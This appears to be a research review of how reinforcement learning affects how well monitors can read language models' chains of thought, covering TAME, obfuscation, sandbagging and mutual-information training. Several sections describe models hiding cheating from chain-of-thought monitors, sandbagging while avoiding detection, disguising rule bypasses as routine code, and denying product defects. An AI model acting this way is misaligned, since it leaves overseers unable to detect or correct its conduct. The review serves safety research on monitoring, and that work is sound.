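$$\text{CI} = \frac{S_{template}/(S_{grounded}+S_{entity})}{p_{template}/(p_{grounded}+p_{entity})}$$

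Mao and colleagues' Cheating Index measures how much attention templates receive relative to their share of the tokens, although it doesn't detect cheating. If templates make up 40% of the tokens and receive 60% of the attention, the index is (0.6/0.4)/(0.4/0.6) = 2.25. A value of 1 means that templates receive attention in proportion to their number.

During training on SPA-VL, template tokens rose from about 28% to 49% of all tokens, or from 0.38 to 0.95 for every non-template token. In layers 8 to 18, attention to templates grew more than this increase in their number would explain. On VIRL, the shift occurred in layers 12 to 24, where attention to templates reached several times the level proportional to their number.

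**Integrated gradients.** Attention can go to a token without affecting the output, so the researchers also used a measure that doesn't rely on it. Integrated gradients increase the inputs gradually from zero to their actual values and add up how strongly the output $F$ responds to each one along the way:

$$\text{IG}_j = x_j\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha x)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

For $F = x_1x_2$ with inputs of 2 and 3, each input gets a score of 3, and the scores add up to the output of 6. Mao and colleagues approximated the integral in 50 steps and averaged the scores per token, so having more template tokens could not by itself raise the result. By step 200 on SPA-VL, template tokens had more influence than image tokens from around layer 8 to 10 onwards. On VIRL, template tokens gained influence in deeper layers while image tokens lost it.

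To find which attention heads contributed to the shift, the researchers patched the trained model, replacing the output of selected heads with their output from before training. The attention ratio in later layers fell most when they replaced heads in layers 8 to 10 for SPA-VL, and in layers 12, 13 and 20 for VIRL. This shows that those heads help direct attention towards templates, but not that the shift makes the reasoning harder to monitor.

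To test that link, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a small number of active features, to find features associated with templates. Weakening 20 of these features per layer in the trained model raised g-mean² more than weakening random features did, by 0.113 on VIRL and 0.093 on SPA-VL. The reverse test gave much weaker evidence. Strengthening the template features in the untrained model lowered g-mean² only slightly more than strengthening random ones, and in a pilot on a third dataset, strengthening random features lowered it more. The template features probably account for part of the decline in monitorability.

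### Rising reward and falling monitorability

On SPA-VL, the reward rose from 0.617 to 0.852 over the 200 steps. The monitorability score, g-mean², rose from 0.648 to 0.685 at around step 80, then fell to 0.394. On VIRL, g-mean² fell from 0.544 at step 100 to 0.302 at step 200 while the reward kept rising.

The score depends on whether each chain of thought is judged monitorable and whether GPT-4o can predict that judgement without seeing the image. On VIRL, a chain of thought counts as monitorable if a text-only model can reach the right answer from it and a model that sees the image confirms the evidence the chain cites. On SPA-VL, the response must receive a safety reward of at least 0.8, and an auditing model must judge the reasoning checkable and not evasive.

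The low g-mean² scores therefore mean that a monitor reading the text could no longer reliably tell which responses had passed both checks. Human monitors given the same job did about as badly, scoring 0.356 on SPA-VL and 0.265 on VIRL. The share of unusable reasoning didn't necessarily rise by as much as g-mean² fell. In a sample from the GRPO-trained models, 49 of 80 responses on SPA-VL and 44 of 80 on VIRL still passed both checks.

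The examples show that the chain of thought can lose detail during training. Before training, when a user asked how to remove malware, it included the observations that the request was defensive and that the image suggested security software. At step 200, it contained only the observation that this was a cybersecurity question calling for safe, general advice. Both versions are legible, but the later one has much less of what Emmons and colleagues call coverage. Less detail was lost in an example from VIRL about the electrons in a sodium atom. The later text was shorter and more formulaic, but it still included the electron shells and an assessment of each statement.

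Mao and colleagues define obfuscation as rising reward with falling monitorability, and they say this definition can't distinguish hidden reasoning from reasoning that has become shorter or skips steps. The model may still use the image without mentioning it, or it may have learned a general response that works without the image. Concealment in the everyday sense would involve an intention to hide something, which the experiment doesn't test for.

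The results also come from single runs of ordinary GRPO with images, so they aren't direct evidence about token weighting in text. They suggest two ways, both untested, that weighting could make the shift worse. Jin and colleagues found that many tokens that depend on an image have low entropy, so an entropy mask would often leave them out. A weight based on attention could give template phrases more credit as the model's attention moves towards them.

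### The TAME remedy

Mao and colleagues' remedy, TAME, adds two things to GRPO. First, the model retries each problem where its reward was low, with a prompt to cite details of the image and avoid stock phrases. It then trains on the improved attempts with that prompt removed, so that it learns to reason this way without it. Second, TAME penalizes the model whenever the template features are more active than before training. The reward doesn't include the judgement of the reasoning's quality.

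The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on SPA-VL. The harm score is better when lower, and the win rate compares helpfulness with GPT-4o's:

| Training | g-mean² | Harm score (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.394 | 6.8 | 63.7 |
| DAPO | 0.412 | 7.2 | 64.2 |
| GRPO with a reward from a monitor | 0.463 | 6.6 | 65.8 |
| Feature penalty only | 0.483 | 6.8 | 64.1 |
| Second attempts only | 0.478 | 7.5 | 67.2 |
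| Second attempts and a penalty on random features | 0.484 | 7.2 | 66.5 |
| TAME | 0.561 | 7.4 | 66.9 |

On VIRL, TAME raised g-mean² from 0.302 to 0.611 and lowered accuracy only from 64.6% to 64.0%. Gemma-3-12B improved from 0.356 to 0.512 on SPA-VL. Two other monitors not used in training also scored higher on TAME's reasoning for both tasks, although the gains varied a lot.

TAME slightly raised the harm score on SPA-VL, and training with it on VIRL lowered Qwen's score on MMMU-Pro, a general benchmark, from 48.6% to 43.0%. GRPO alone accounted for 4.0 of those 5.6 points. TAME also requires extra responses and an additional pass through the original model. In a blind comparison on SPA-VL, human judges more often preferred TAME's reasoning for ease of checking and GRPO's for fluency.

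Part of TAME's gain over GRPO may come from stopping earlier. On SPA-VL, TAME's run ended near step 100, when its reward levelled off, while the GRPO result is from step 200. At around step 80, GRPO's g-mean² was 0.685, higher than TAME's final 0.561. Stopping GRPO then would have lowered its final reward, so a comparison at equal reward would show how much of the benefit is due to TAME. The evidence for TAME is stronger on VIRL, where GRPO scored 0.544 at step 100, below TAME's final 0.611.

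The feature penalty also sends gradients through the model's activations, and this kind of pressure damaged the probes most in Fel and colleagues' experiments. The model could in principle learn to represent templates in a form that the penalty misses, but the improvement with other monitors and human judges suggests that this was not the main effect here.

### Illegible reasoning after training

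Some reports describe a more obvious kind of movement, in which the text stops making sense. A 2025 paper by Jose, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, reported frequent gibberish from DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. GPT-4o scored the responses for illegibility, and the average was 4.30, with higher scores meaning less readable text.

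That result has not held up for R1. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2026) reran the experiment with the same code but a different hosting company. The average score fell to 2.28, and no response scored above 5. The share of correct answers rose from 36.6% to 40.5%, which suggests the original host had set the model up badly. In reply, Jose called the criticism convincing and agreed that the paper doesn't support some of its conclusions about R1. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and problems with using language models to judge it.

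On the questions where the original responses were least legible, 78% of the answers were wrong, compared with 48% when the same questions were rerun on the other host. The model therefore did better with readable reasoning. But a faulty setup could have caused both the gibberish and the wrong answers, so the comparison doesn't show whether the gibberish itself affected accuracy, or whether it was better or worse than writing nothing. Jose points to another experiment, with 100 responses to each of 100 questions, that found very little overall correlation between legibility and accuracy.

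OpenAI's o3 seems to be a more genuine case of illegible reasoning. According to nostalgebraist, its reasoning on GPQA typically starts out strange but readable and soon becomes very hard to follow. The contrast with R1 suggests that rewarding correct answers doesn't inevitably make reasoning illegible. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training on correctness alone lowered legibility by only 2.1 points from the untrained model, on a measure where another method averaged 94.1.

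A model could also learn to reason while writing text that shows none of its reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested this with filler tokens, such as counting or strings of dots, which give a model more positions at which to compute. The researchers trained Qwen3-235B by reinforcement learning on four-digit multiplication and let it write any amount of filler. Its accuracy without filler rose from 42.0% to 66.5% during training. In a later test on 10,000 problems, it scored 73.6% with random numbers as filler and 73.2% without, which was not a statistically significant difference. In this case, rewarding correct answers did not teach the model a lasting ability to use filler for reasoning.

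Ratings of how readable a text looks would miss a change like the one in the ticket example. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) uses a test that comes closer to measuring what the words do. The test cuts off a chain of thought before the answer, hides the problem, and has either the model that wrote the text or a different one predict where the reasoning is heading. If training made a model better at predicting answers from its own unfinished reasoning while other models got worse at it, that reasoning would probably contain information that only the model that wrote it could use.

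## Effects on faithfulness and on what a monitor can detect

No known study has trained a model with token weighting and then measured how well a monitor can read its reasoning. In the nearest experiments, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues masked whole spans of text but measured word overlap rather than monitorability. Mao and colleagues did measure monitorability, which fell late in training, but they used ordinary GRPO without token weighting. The evidence below is therefore indirect, and applying it to token weighting requires further argument.

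### Early gains that stall

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tracked monitorability during ordinary GRPO training. The title refers to earlier reports that reasoning becomes easier to monitor early in RLVR, even though the reward does not target this. They trained two models that could already write long chains of thought: Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model previously trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They rewarded correct results, with a small bonus for using the right format.

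Each main run lasted 800 steps and used mathematics, code, science or instruction-following tasks, or a mixture of these. In an instruction-following task, a program checks whether the response obeys stated constraints, such as a word limit.

Most of the tests were hint tests in which the hint pointed to a wrong answer. For multiple-choice questions, the prompt attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, included what looked like leaked grading code, or told the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the answer. Another language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, acted as the monitor. The table shows the change in g-mean², averaged over both models and over tests in science, code and general knowledge. The first column compares the best score in the first 300 steps with the score before training, and the second compares later scores with that early peak:

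| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | -0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Monitorability rose quickly and then mostly levelled off. Only the full mixture kept improving by much. Some scores also fell, which the averages don't show. Training Qwen3-4B on science lowered its monitorability slightly on science questions and considerably on code. The model also did worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

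The early gains are probably somewhat overstated, because they use the best score from a series of measurements. Suppose the true score never changed, the measurement error had a standard deviation of 0.03, and the researchers tested ten checkpoints. The best of the ten would still exceed the true score by about 0.05 on average. That could explain most of the gain from science training, but not the gains of 0.15 and 0.17.

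### Instruction-following data and capability

Instruction-following data helped most in combination with other data. These are the highest average g-mean² scores that each model reached:

| Model | Instruction following only | All except instruction following | All four kinds | All except instruction following, then instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.603 | 0.542 | 0.633 | 0.639 |
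| 1.5B model | 0.388 | 0.420 | 0.500 | 0.566 |

Adding instruction-following tasks to the mixture raised the peak by 0.09 for the larger model and 0.08 for the smaller one. Training the smaller model on only those tasks gave a lower peak than training it on the mixture without them. The two-stage run in the last column did best, but it lasted 1,200 steps, so some of its lead may come from the extra training.

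Xiong and colleagues suggest that learning to satisfy constraints makes a model's reasoning more consistent with its output. Another possible explanation is that these tasks teach a model to address everything in the prompt, including a hint. The model would then mention hints more often, which would raise g-mean², even if its reasoning had not become a better account of how it reached the answer.

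Monitorability did not consistently rise with capability. In the 1.5B model, more accurate checkpoints tended to be more monitorable in mathematics but often less monitorable elsewhere. Training this model only on instruction following substantially reduced its performance on other tasks. In Qwen3-4B, more accurate checkpoints tended to be less monitorable in mathematics and more monitorable in code. The accuracy gains reported for token weighting methods are therefore weak evidence of how those methods affect monitorability.

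### Lower entropy and more attention to the prompt

To find out what caused the gains, Xiong and colleagues compared g-mean² with the average token entropy of responses to prompts without hints. Checkpoints with lower entropy were usually more monitorable, with a correlation of about -0.82 for the 1.5B model on MedQA, a set of medical questions. Xiong and colleagues suggest that training makes the model settle on a narrower set of reasoning patterns, which are easier to monitor. RLVR researchers often call this narrowing "sharpening".

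A correlation between entropy and monitorability across checkpoints is weak evidence that one affects the other, because entropy tends to fall during training while monitorability tends to rise early on. Any other property that changes steadily over the same period would also correlate with both.

An experiment by Xiong and colleagues gives the explanation some further support. They trained the 1.5B model for 400 steps on easy, medium or hard mathematics problems. Average g-mean² was 0.39 after easy problems, 0.36 after medium ones and 0.21 after hard ones. On mathematics tests, it was 0.45 after easy problems and 0.06 after hard ones. The researchers hypothesise that the model succeeded too rarely on hard problems for training to sharpen its distribution. But training on hard problems also left the model less accurate, so the lower g-mean² could come from other effects of learning little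 rather than from a lack of sharpening.

They also measured how much attention each part of the text gave to the others. For tokens in a span $S$ attending to a span $T$, the measure is:

$$M(S\to T)=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in T}A^{(l,h)}_{i,j}$$

$A^{(l,h)}_{i,j}$ is the attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. The result is the share of attention that an average token in $S$ gives to the whole of $T$. Monitorability correlated positively, and most clearly, with attention to the prompt from both the reasoning and the answer, and it correlated negatively with attention from the answer to the reasoning. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the gains did not come from answers relying more on the reasoning.

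Response length could produce some of this pattern. If an answer token spreads its attention evenly over a 200-token prompt and an 1,800-token chain of thought, the prompt receives 10% of the attention. If the chain of thought shrinks to 800 tokens, the prompt receives 20%, even though the attention is still spread evenly.

The attention result also raises a doubt about the hint test, because the hint is in the prompt and a model that attends more to the prompt may be more likely to mention it. Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability", in which the model discusses the hint but its reasoning has little influence on the answer.

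The researchers checked this by changing the conclusion of a finished chain of thought and seeing whether the model's answer changed to match. On most tasks, Qwen3-4B depended more on the altered reasoning when g-mean² was higher. In the 1.5B model, the two measures agreed in mathematics but not consistently in general knowledge.

The finding that answers did not rely more on the reasoning partly contradicts the conclusion drawn from attention, and it comes from a more direct test. But a stronger model wrote the reasoning for several of the datasets, so the test measures whether a model follows a chain of thought it is given. A model might do that and still omit the real reason for its answer from the reasoning it writes itself, so the finding is uncertain.

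### Length and the scale of training

OpenAI's work emphasizes the length of the reasoning more. Guan and colleagues used hint-style evaluations and two other kinds. In one, a correct answer almost certainly requires a known theorem, and the monitor has to find that theorem in the reasoning. In the other, the model gets an impossible coding task, so passing the task's tests proves that it cheated, and the monitor has to detect the cheating.

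The same model was generally easier to monitor when it was set to reason for longer. A smaller model reasoning at length could match the performance of a larger model reasoning briefly and be easier to monitor, but it used more compute in total. The chain of thought alone was much more informative to a monitor than the model's actions and final answers alone.

They then tracked monitorability through large reinforcement learning runs for two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In both runs, it rose at first and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable dip partway through the Codex Max run. These changes largely followed the number of reasoning tokens. Monitorability also rose early and then stalled in Xiong and colleagues' much smaller models.

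o3's scores fell on three of the simpler tests. On two, the model had begun to write less reasoning. On the third, a sandbagging test, it had almost stopped changing its behaviour in response to the prompt, so its score was mostly noise. Guan and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had not meaningfully reduced monitorability at that scale, but cautioned that they had only two runs.

Xiong and colleagues got a different result when they varied the response length allowed during training. They trained the 1.5B model on mathematics with limits of 4,096, 6,144 and 8,192 tokens, and average g-mean² was 0.36, 0.34 and 0.29 respectively. The score fell most on code, from 0.47 to 0.30, and hardly changed on general knowledge. Accuracy rose slightly with the limit. They suggest that a tight limit favours concise, informative reasoning over the diffuse or redundant reasoning that room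 for longer responses encourages.

The two results can both be right because Guan and colleagues asked a trained model for more reasoning, while Xiong and colleagues changed the conditions under which a model learned to reason.

A later OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), is less reassuring about scale. It examined models' ability to solve problems without a chain of thought and their controllability, which is the ability to shape the chain of thought on request, for example by avoiding certain words. Either ability could make monitoring harder.

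The first ability improved with some changes in architecture and as the base model got better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models could increase the second. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

A model that can reason without text has to write its reasoning down for fewer tasks. The finding on controllability is more directly relevant to token weighting, because it identifies reinforcement learning as a possible cause. It is an open question whether the distribution of credit across tokens affects controllability.

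### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, using the tests that Guan and colleagues developed. A monitor reading only the chain of thought did worse on Astra at most reasoning lengths, though the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. Most of the overall decline came from shorter chains of thought, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed, and some of which were empty or nearly empty.

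In a test of destructive actions, and in a medical test that added the patient's own opinion to the prompt, Astra remained harder to monitor than Sol even when both models wrote long chains of thought of similar length. The added information influenced Astra's answers, but Astra gave reasons that seemed unrelated to it. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a way around the rules as ordinary code modularization, while Sol wrote more openly about bypassing the constraint.

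Astra was also much better at controlling its reasoning. When chains of thought were 750 to 1,250 tokens long, it followed instructions about their text in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When OpenAI told the models to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection, a chain-of-thought monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's sandbagged answers but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text.

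When the UK AI Security Institute measured what the models could do without a chain of thought, it put Astra's time horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to solve problems that the model gets right 50% of the time. The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

The causes of the rise in controllability are in dispute. Astra makes limited use of recurrent depth, which means it processes the same text several times before writing the next token and so can do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture do not explain the rise, and fairly confident that it applied no significant direct pressure to the chain of thought. It reports that controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier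 models, and that the rise correlates with the ability to work without a chain of thought.

*Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), a commentary on the system card, argues that greater capability cannot fully explain the decline, because it is larger than past trends would predict. It also cites OpenAI's March 2026 report that reinforcement learning reduced controllability.

None of this is evidence for or against token weighting. Astra and Sol differ in architecture, pretraining data and how OpenAI graded responses during reinforcement learning, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of how credit was distributed. If recurrent depth contributed to the decline, it would have done so with any token weights. The disclosure is more useful as a warning about measurement, because a comparison at one reasoning setting could not have separated the effect of length from the effect of less informative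 text.

### When the reward depends on the reasoning text

Direct pressure on the text of the reasoning can also reduce monitorability, and OpenAI has both deliberate and accidental examples. Guan and colleagues trained models the size of o4-mini to obscure their reasoning. One run rewarded the model when its later actions were hard to predict from its chain of thought. Monitorability fell sharply, mainly because the model wrote much less. Monitorability kept falling after the length had stabilised, and some chains of thought then consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel".

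A second run penalised the model for mentioning three specific topics, including cheating on the reward. Monitorability fell slightly on one of 13 evaluations, impossible coding tasks, but did not decline in general. Guan and colleagues suspect that the topics seldom came up in the training problems, so the penalty rarely applied.

OpenAI disclosed that it had mistakenly graded chains of thought in some of the reinforcement learning runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models, all of which it released. Its analysis found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a reviewer for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

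These cases suggest that weak or narrow pressure on the text need not cause a large, general loss of monitorability. Token weighting usually applies less such pressure, although HICRA's bonus for planning phrases comes closest to it, and feedback spillover can still affect the reasoning. But token weighting also changes entropy, response length and possibly how the model uses earlier text. Each of these changes could affect monitoring even if training doesn't reward hiding information.

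### Entropy masks and the gains from sharpening

Training with the forking-token mask kept average entropy higher than training on all tokens. If lower entropy causes the early gains in monitorability, a model trained with the mask should gain less. The best support for this prediction is the -0.82 correlation and the poor scores after training on hard problems.

Average entropy may be the wrong quantity to measure. Suppose forks make up 20% of tokens and average 1.2 nats, while the rest average 0.02. The overall average is 0.256 nats. If the mask raises the average at forks to 1.5, the overall average rises to 0.316, although the other 80% of tokens are as predictable as before. Much of that entropy could come from choices between solution methods, while whether the model mentions a hint may depend on only a few positions among thousands.

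Sharpening can also either increase or reduce disclosure, depending on how often the model already discloses. Suppose a model mentions a hint in 60% of the responses that the hint influenced. A simple way to represent sharpening is to cube the probabilities of mentioning and not mentioning the hint, then rescale them to sum to 1. This raises the rate of mentioning to 77%, but it would lower a starting rate of 40% to 23%. A mask that preserves entropy would prevent both changes. This effect of sharpening might also help to explain why Xiong and colleagues' results depended so much on the training data, since different data could favour different habits.

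The prediction doesn't extend to every method that uses entropy. Training with the entropy bonus from Cheng and colleagues ended with lower entropy than ordinary GRPO, so the same reasoning would predict a larger gain in monitorability. Comparing the mask with the bonus would be a good test of the sharpening explanation, because both emphasise uncertain tokens but move average entropy in opposite directions.

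### Longer responses

The mask also lengthened responses, by 24% to 61% depending on the model. More text gives a model more opportunities to mention what influenced it. Suppose each stretch of 1,000 tokens independently has a 20% chance of revealing that the model used a hint, and a 1% chance of causing a false alarm when it didn't. Lengthening the reasoning from 5,000 to 8,000 tokens then raises the true positive rate from 67% to 83% and lowers the true negative rate from 95% to 92%, so the g-mean² rises from 0.64 to 0.77.

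Evidence from OpenAI supports this prediction in several settings. Monitorability rose when Guan and colleagues set models to reason for longer. During training, it largely followed the length of the reasoning, and it fell when obfuscation training shortened the text. Astra's short chains of thought fit the same pattern.

This argument rests on the doubtful assumption that the added text is as informative as the rest. A masked model might spend its extra tokens rechecking its algebra. If a model has gone 5,000 tokens without mentioning a hint, it may be less likely to mention it in the next 3,000.

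Xiong and colleagues' experiment with response limits supports the opposite prediction, that a model that learns to write longer responses becomes harder to monitor. But the experiment used one small model and one kind of training data, and it changed the limit rather than the token weights. A tight limit penalises long responses because the software cuts them off before the answer. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the mask, trained their 32B model with a limit of 20,480 tokens, and after training with the mask its responses averaged about 7,000 tokens on the benchmarks. A limit that far above the average would give the model little reason to shorten most responses, with or without a mask.

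A fair comparison needs results at matched lengths as well as overall scores. Suppose an ordinary model scores 0.50 on monitorability when it writes its usual 4,000 tokens and 0.60 when set to write 6,000, while a masked model normally writes 6,000 tokens and scores 0.55. The masked model is easier to monitor when each model writes its usual length, but harder to monitor when both write 6,000 tokens. The first result might matter most to someone choosing which model to deploy. The second would show that the mask had made the text less informative for its length, and that the masked model scored higher overall only because it wrote more.

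Reasoning length currently seems a better guide than entropy to how entropy masks affect monitorability, because Guan and colleagues changed the amount of reasoning within a single model, while the evidence on entropy is almost entirely correlational. The evidence on length suggests that these masks improve monitorability slightly. Confidence in this is low, since nobody has shown that the extra text a mask produces affects monitorability in the same way as the extra text from a higher reasoning setting.

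### Attention weights and reliance on the reasoning

Attention-based weighting could strengthen the link between the reasoning and the answer. If successful responses make good use of the definitions and intermediate results that FAI weights more heavily, training might teach the model to write down more of what its later steps depend on. A monitor would then see more of what determined the answer. This is plausible because, in Dong and colleagues' experiment, blocking the tokens with the highest attention flow changed the answer far more often than blocking random ones.

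But the weights don't train the model to attend to its reasoning. The model could learn to define more quantities and restate more results while its answer still depended mainly on the prompt. The chain of thought would then look better organised without being a better guide to the answer. The answer can also depend on parts of the text that reveal very little, since most of FlowTracer's gain came from punctuation and other delimiters.

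Xiong and colleagues' attention results complicate the prediction further. Monitorability tended to be lower when the answer attended more to the reasoning, and higher when the reasoning attended more to the prompt. A method that increases the answer's attention to the reasoning might therefore lower g-mean². FlowTracer, which traces attention from the question to the answer, favours tokens that link the reasoning to the prompt and tokens that link the answer to the reasoning, so the correlations give no clear prediction for it. The correlations also average over every head and layer, whereas FAI uses only the heads with the longest reach in a few middle layers.

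Running the hint test and the altered-conclusion test on the same model would help to tell real reliance from its appearance:

- If both scores rose, the model would be disclosing more influences and also depending more on its reasoning.
- If only the hint score rose, the model might be discussing its prompt more thoroughly without using the discussion.
- If only dependence on the reasoning rose, the answer would follow the text more closely, but the text could still omit the hint that shaped it.

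### What a direct test would need

A researcher could run the missing experiment by training copies of one model on the same problems with uniform credit, an entropy mask, attention-based weights and, as a control, a random mask of the same size. This would take fairly little compute, since Xiong and colleagues obtained their results with models of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters.

Guan and colleagues have already released the code for g-mean², most of their evaluation datasets, and a filter that makes results from hint-based tests less sensitive to noise. An experiment using these tools would have to keep the hints and the monitor the same throughout. It should also include tests that don't depend on hints, because a model could improve on hint-based tests just by paying more attention to its prompt.

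Detecting small effects would take a lot of data. To distinguish a true positive rate of 60% from one of 65%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need about 1,470 independent hint-influenced responses from each model. Responses to the same question are not independent, so the real number would be higher. Each method would also need several training runs, because a difference between single runs could come from chance variation in training.

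## Training methods meant to keep reasoning informative and readable

Token weighting gives a model no direct incentive to write down what influenced its answer. A developer could pair it with a method that does, and TAME and instruction-following data are two candidates. Other methods reward reasoning that predicts the output, train the answer to depend on the reasoning instead of the prompt, or let a weaker model write part of the response. No known experiment combines any of these with an entropy or attention weight, so we can only infer how they would interact.

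### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a separate stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought $Z$ carries information about its output $O$. The measure is mutual information, given the prompt $X$:

$$I(O;Z\mid X) = H(O\mid X) - H(O\mid X,Z)$$

As in the earlier bound on a token's credit, it measures a reduction in uncertainty, here about the output after reading the chain of thought. Suppose a model's code either solves a task or cheats on the tests, and its reasoning describes either honest work or cheating. Each row below gives the probabilities of the four combinations:

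| Case | Honest text, honest code | Honest text, cheating code | Cheating text, honest code | Cheating text, cheating code | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Matched | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Reversed | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always hidden | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reversed case scores as high as the matched one, although its text is misleading. The last case scores zero because the output never varies, so the text has no uncertainty to remove.

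The training program estimates mutual information from the group of responses that GRPO already needs:

1. For a prompt $x$, the model writes $n$ chains of thought $z_1,\dots,z_n$, each followed by an output $o_i$.
2. The program calculates how probable each output would be after every chain of thought in the group.
3. Each response earns a reward for how much its own chain of thought raises the probability of its output above the group average:

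$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\ln \pi(o_i\mid x,z_i) - \ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\right)\right]$$

4. The program caps the rewards at the group's 75th percentile, so the update concentrates on the less informative responses.

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.1 after each of three others. The average is 0.275, and the term in brackets is $\ln(0.8/0.275)$, about 1.07 nats. If the output has the same probability after all four chains, the reward is zero.

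A model could raise this reward by inventing a private code, such as always writing "let me simplify" before it cheats. Anwar and colleagues therefore penalise the model for responding to a given prompt and chain of thought differently from how it would have at the start of this stage. The starting model would seldom cheat after "let me simplify", so giving the phrase a new meaning incurs a large penalty. The gradient from the reward reaches only the reasoning tokens, and that from the penalty reaches only the output tokens.

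The penalty also preserves any private meanings that words already have for the starting model. In the earlier ticket example, "But" had come to mark the result of a date check that no longer appeared in the text. The word would count as informative about the answer, and the penalty would discourage the model from changing that meaning.

### Recovery in three degraded models

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative. One was GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable parameters, after 200 steps of training that penalised long responses. They scored its reasoning out of 4, using the geometric mean of the legibility and coverage ratings from Emmons and colleagues. On GPQA-Diamond, the length penalty had lowered the score from 3.79 to 3.48. The method recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. It also recovered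 42% of a smaller loss on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge benchmark, and 24% of the loss on AIME.

The size of this recovery is uncertain. In a separate comparison in the paper, the recovered model scores 3.465 on GPQA-Diamond, slightly below the 3.480 of the compressed model it started from. The two figures presumably come from different scoring runs. Accuracy did not fall, and on AIME it rose from 58.8% to 64.2%, still well below the 77.9% measured before compression.

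The other two models misbehaved and hid it. One was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to pass visible programming tests while evading a chain-of-thought monitor. The other was GPT-OSS-120B in the role of a customer-support agent for a fictional company. Training on invented documents had taught it to deny known product defects, and further documents described a monitor that looked for such concealment. The last row of this table multiplies the average rates above it:

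| Measure | Programming: before | Reward only | Reward and penalty | Support: before | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating or false denial (%) | 86.3 | 10.7 | 26.6 | 55.6 | 24.5 |
| Monitor's true positive rate (%) | 1.4 | 54.5 | 37.4 | 39.5 | 93.1 |
| Monitor's false positive rate (%) | 2.9 | 20.1 | 3.9 | 9.4 | 0.8 |
| g-mean² | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.92 |

The support model improved on every measure. On the programming task, training without the penalty gave a higher g-mean², but the model solved only 20.7% of the problems, compared with 48.6% with the penalty. Anwar and colleagues prefer the version with the penalty because it also raises few false alarms, though the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating.

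Much of the improvement came from the model cheating less. The original cheating model solved 47.6% of the problems when it continued from the recovered model's chains of thought, compared with 12.0% when it used its own. The recovered model had mostly learned to write reasoning that already led to honest code. The true positive rate also rose, so the remaining cheating had become easier to detect.

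The training also made a model that had not been degraded easier to monitor. This was a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and a monitor predicted from its partial reasoning whether the response would be safe. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the monitor's balanced accuracy rose from 60.5% to 70.2%. A linear probe on the model's activations also improved, from 71.4% to 80.2%.

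### What a predictive chain of thought can leave out

A chain of thought can predict an answer without explaining it. If a model in the hint test picks D 85% of the time because of a hint, writing "the answer is D" earns as much reward as writing that the hint was the reason. If the model always followed the hint, the prompt alone would determine the answer, and no chain of thought could earn any reward. All ten published examples of recovered reasoning from the support model cite the internal evidence of a defect but also state the answer, so they don't show which of the two earned the reward.

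Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) showed in an earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, that some mutual information is necessary but not sufficient for monitoring. One reason is that the monitor can fail to extract information that the text contains, which they call the information gap.

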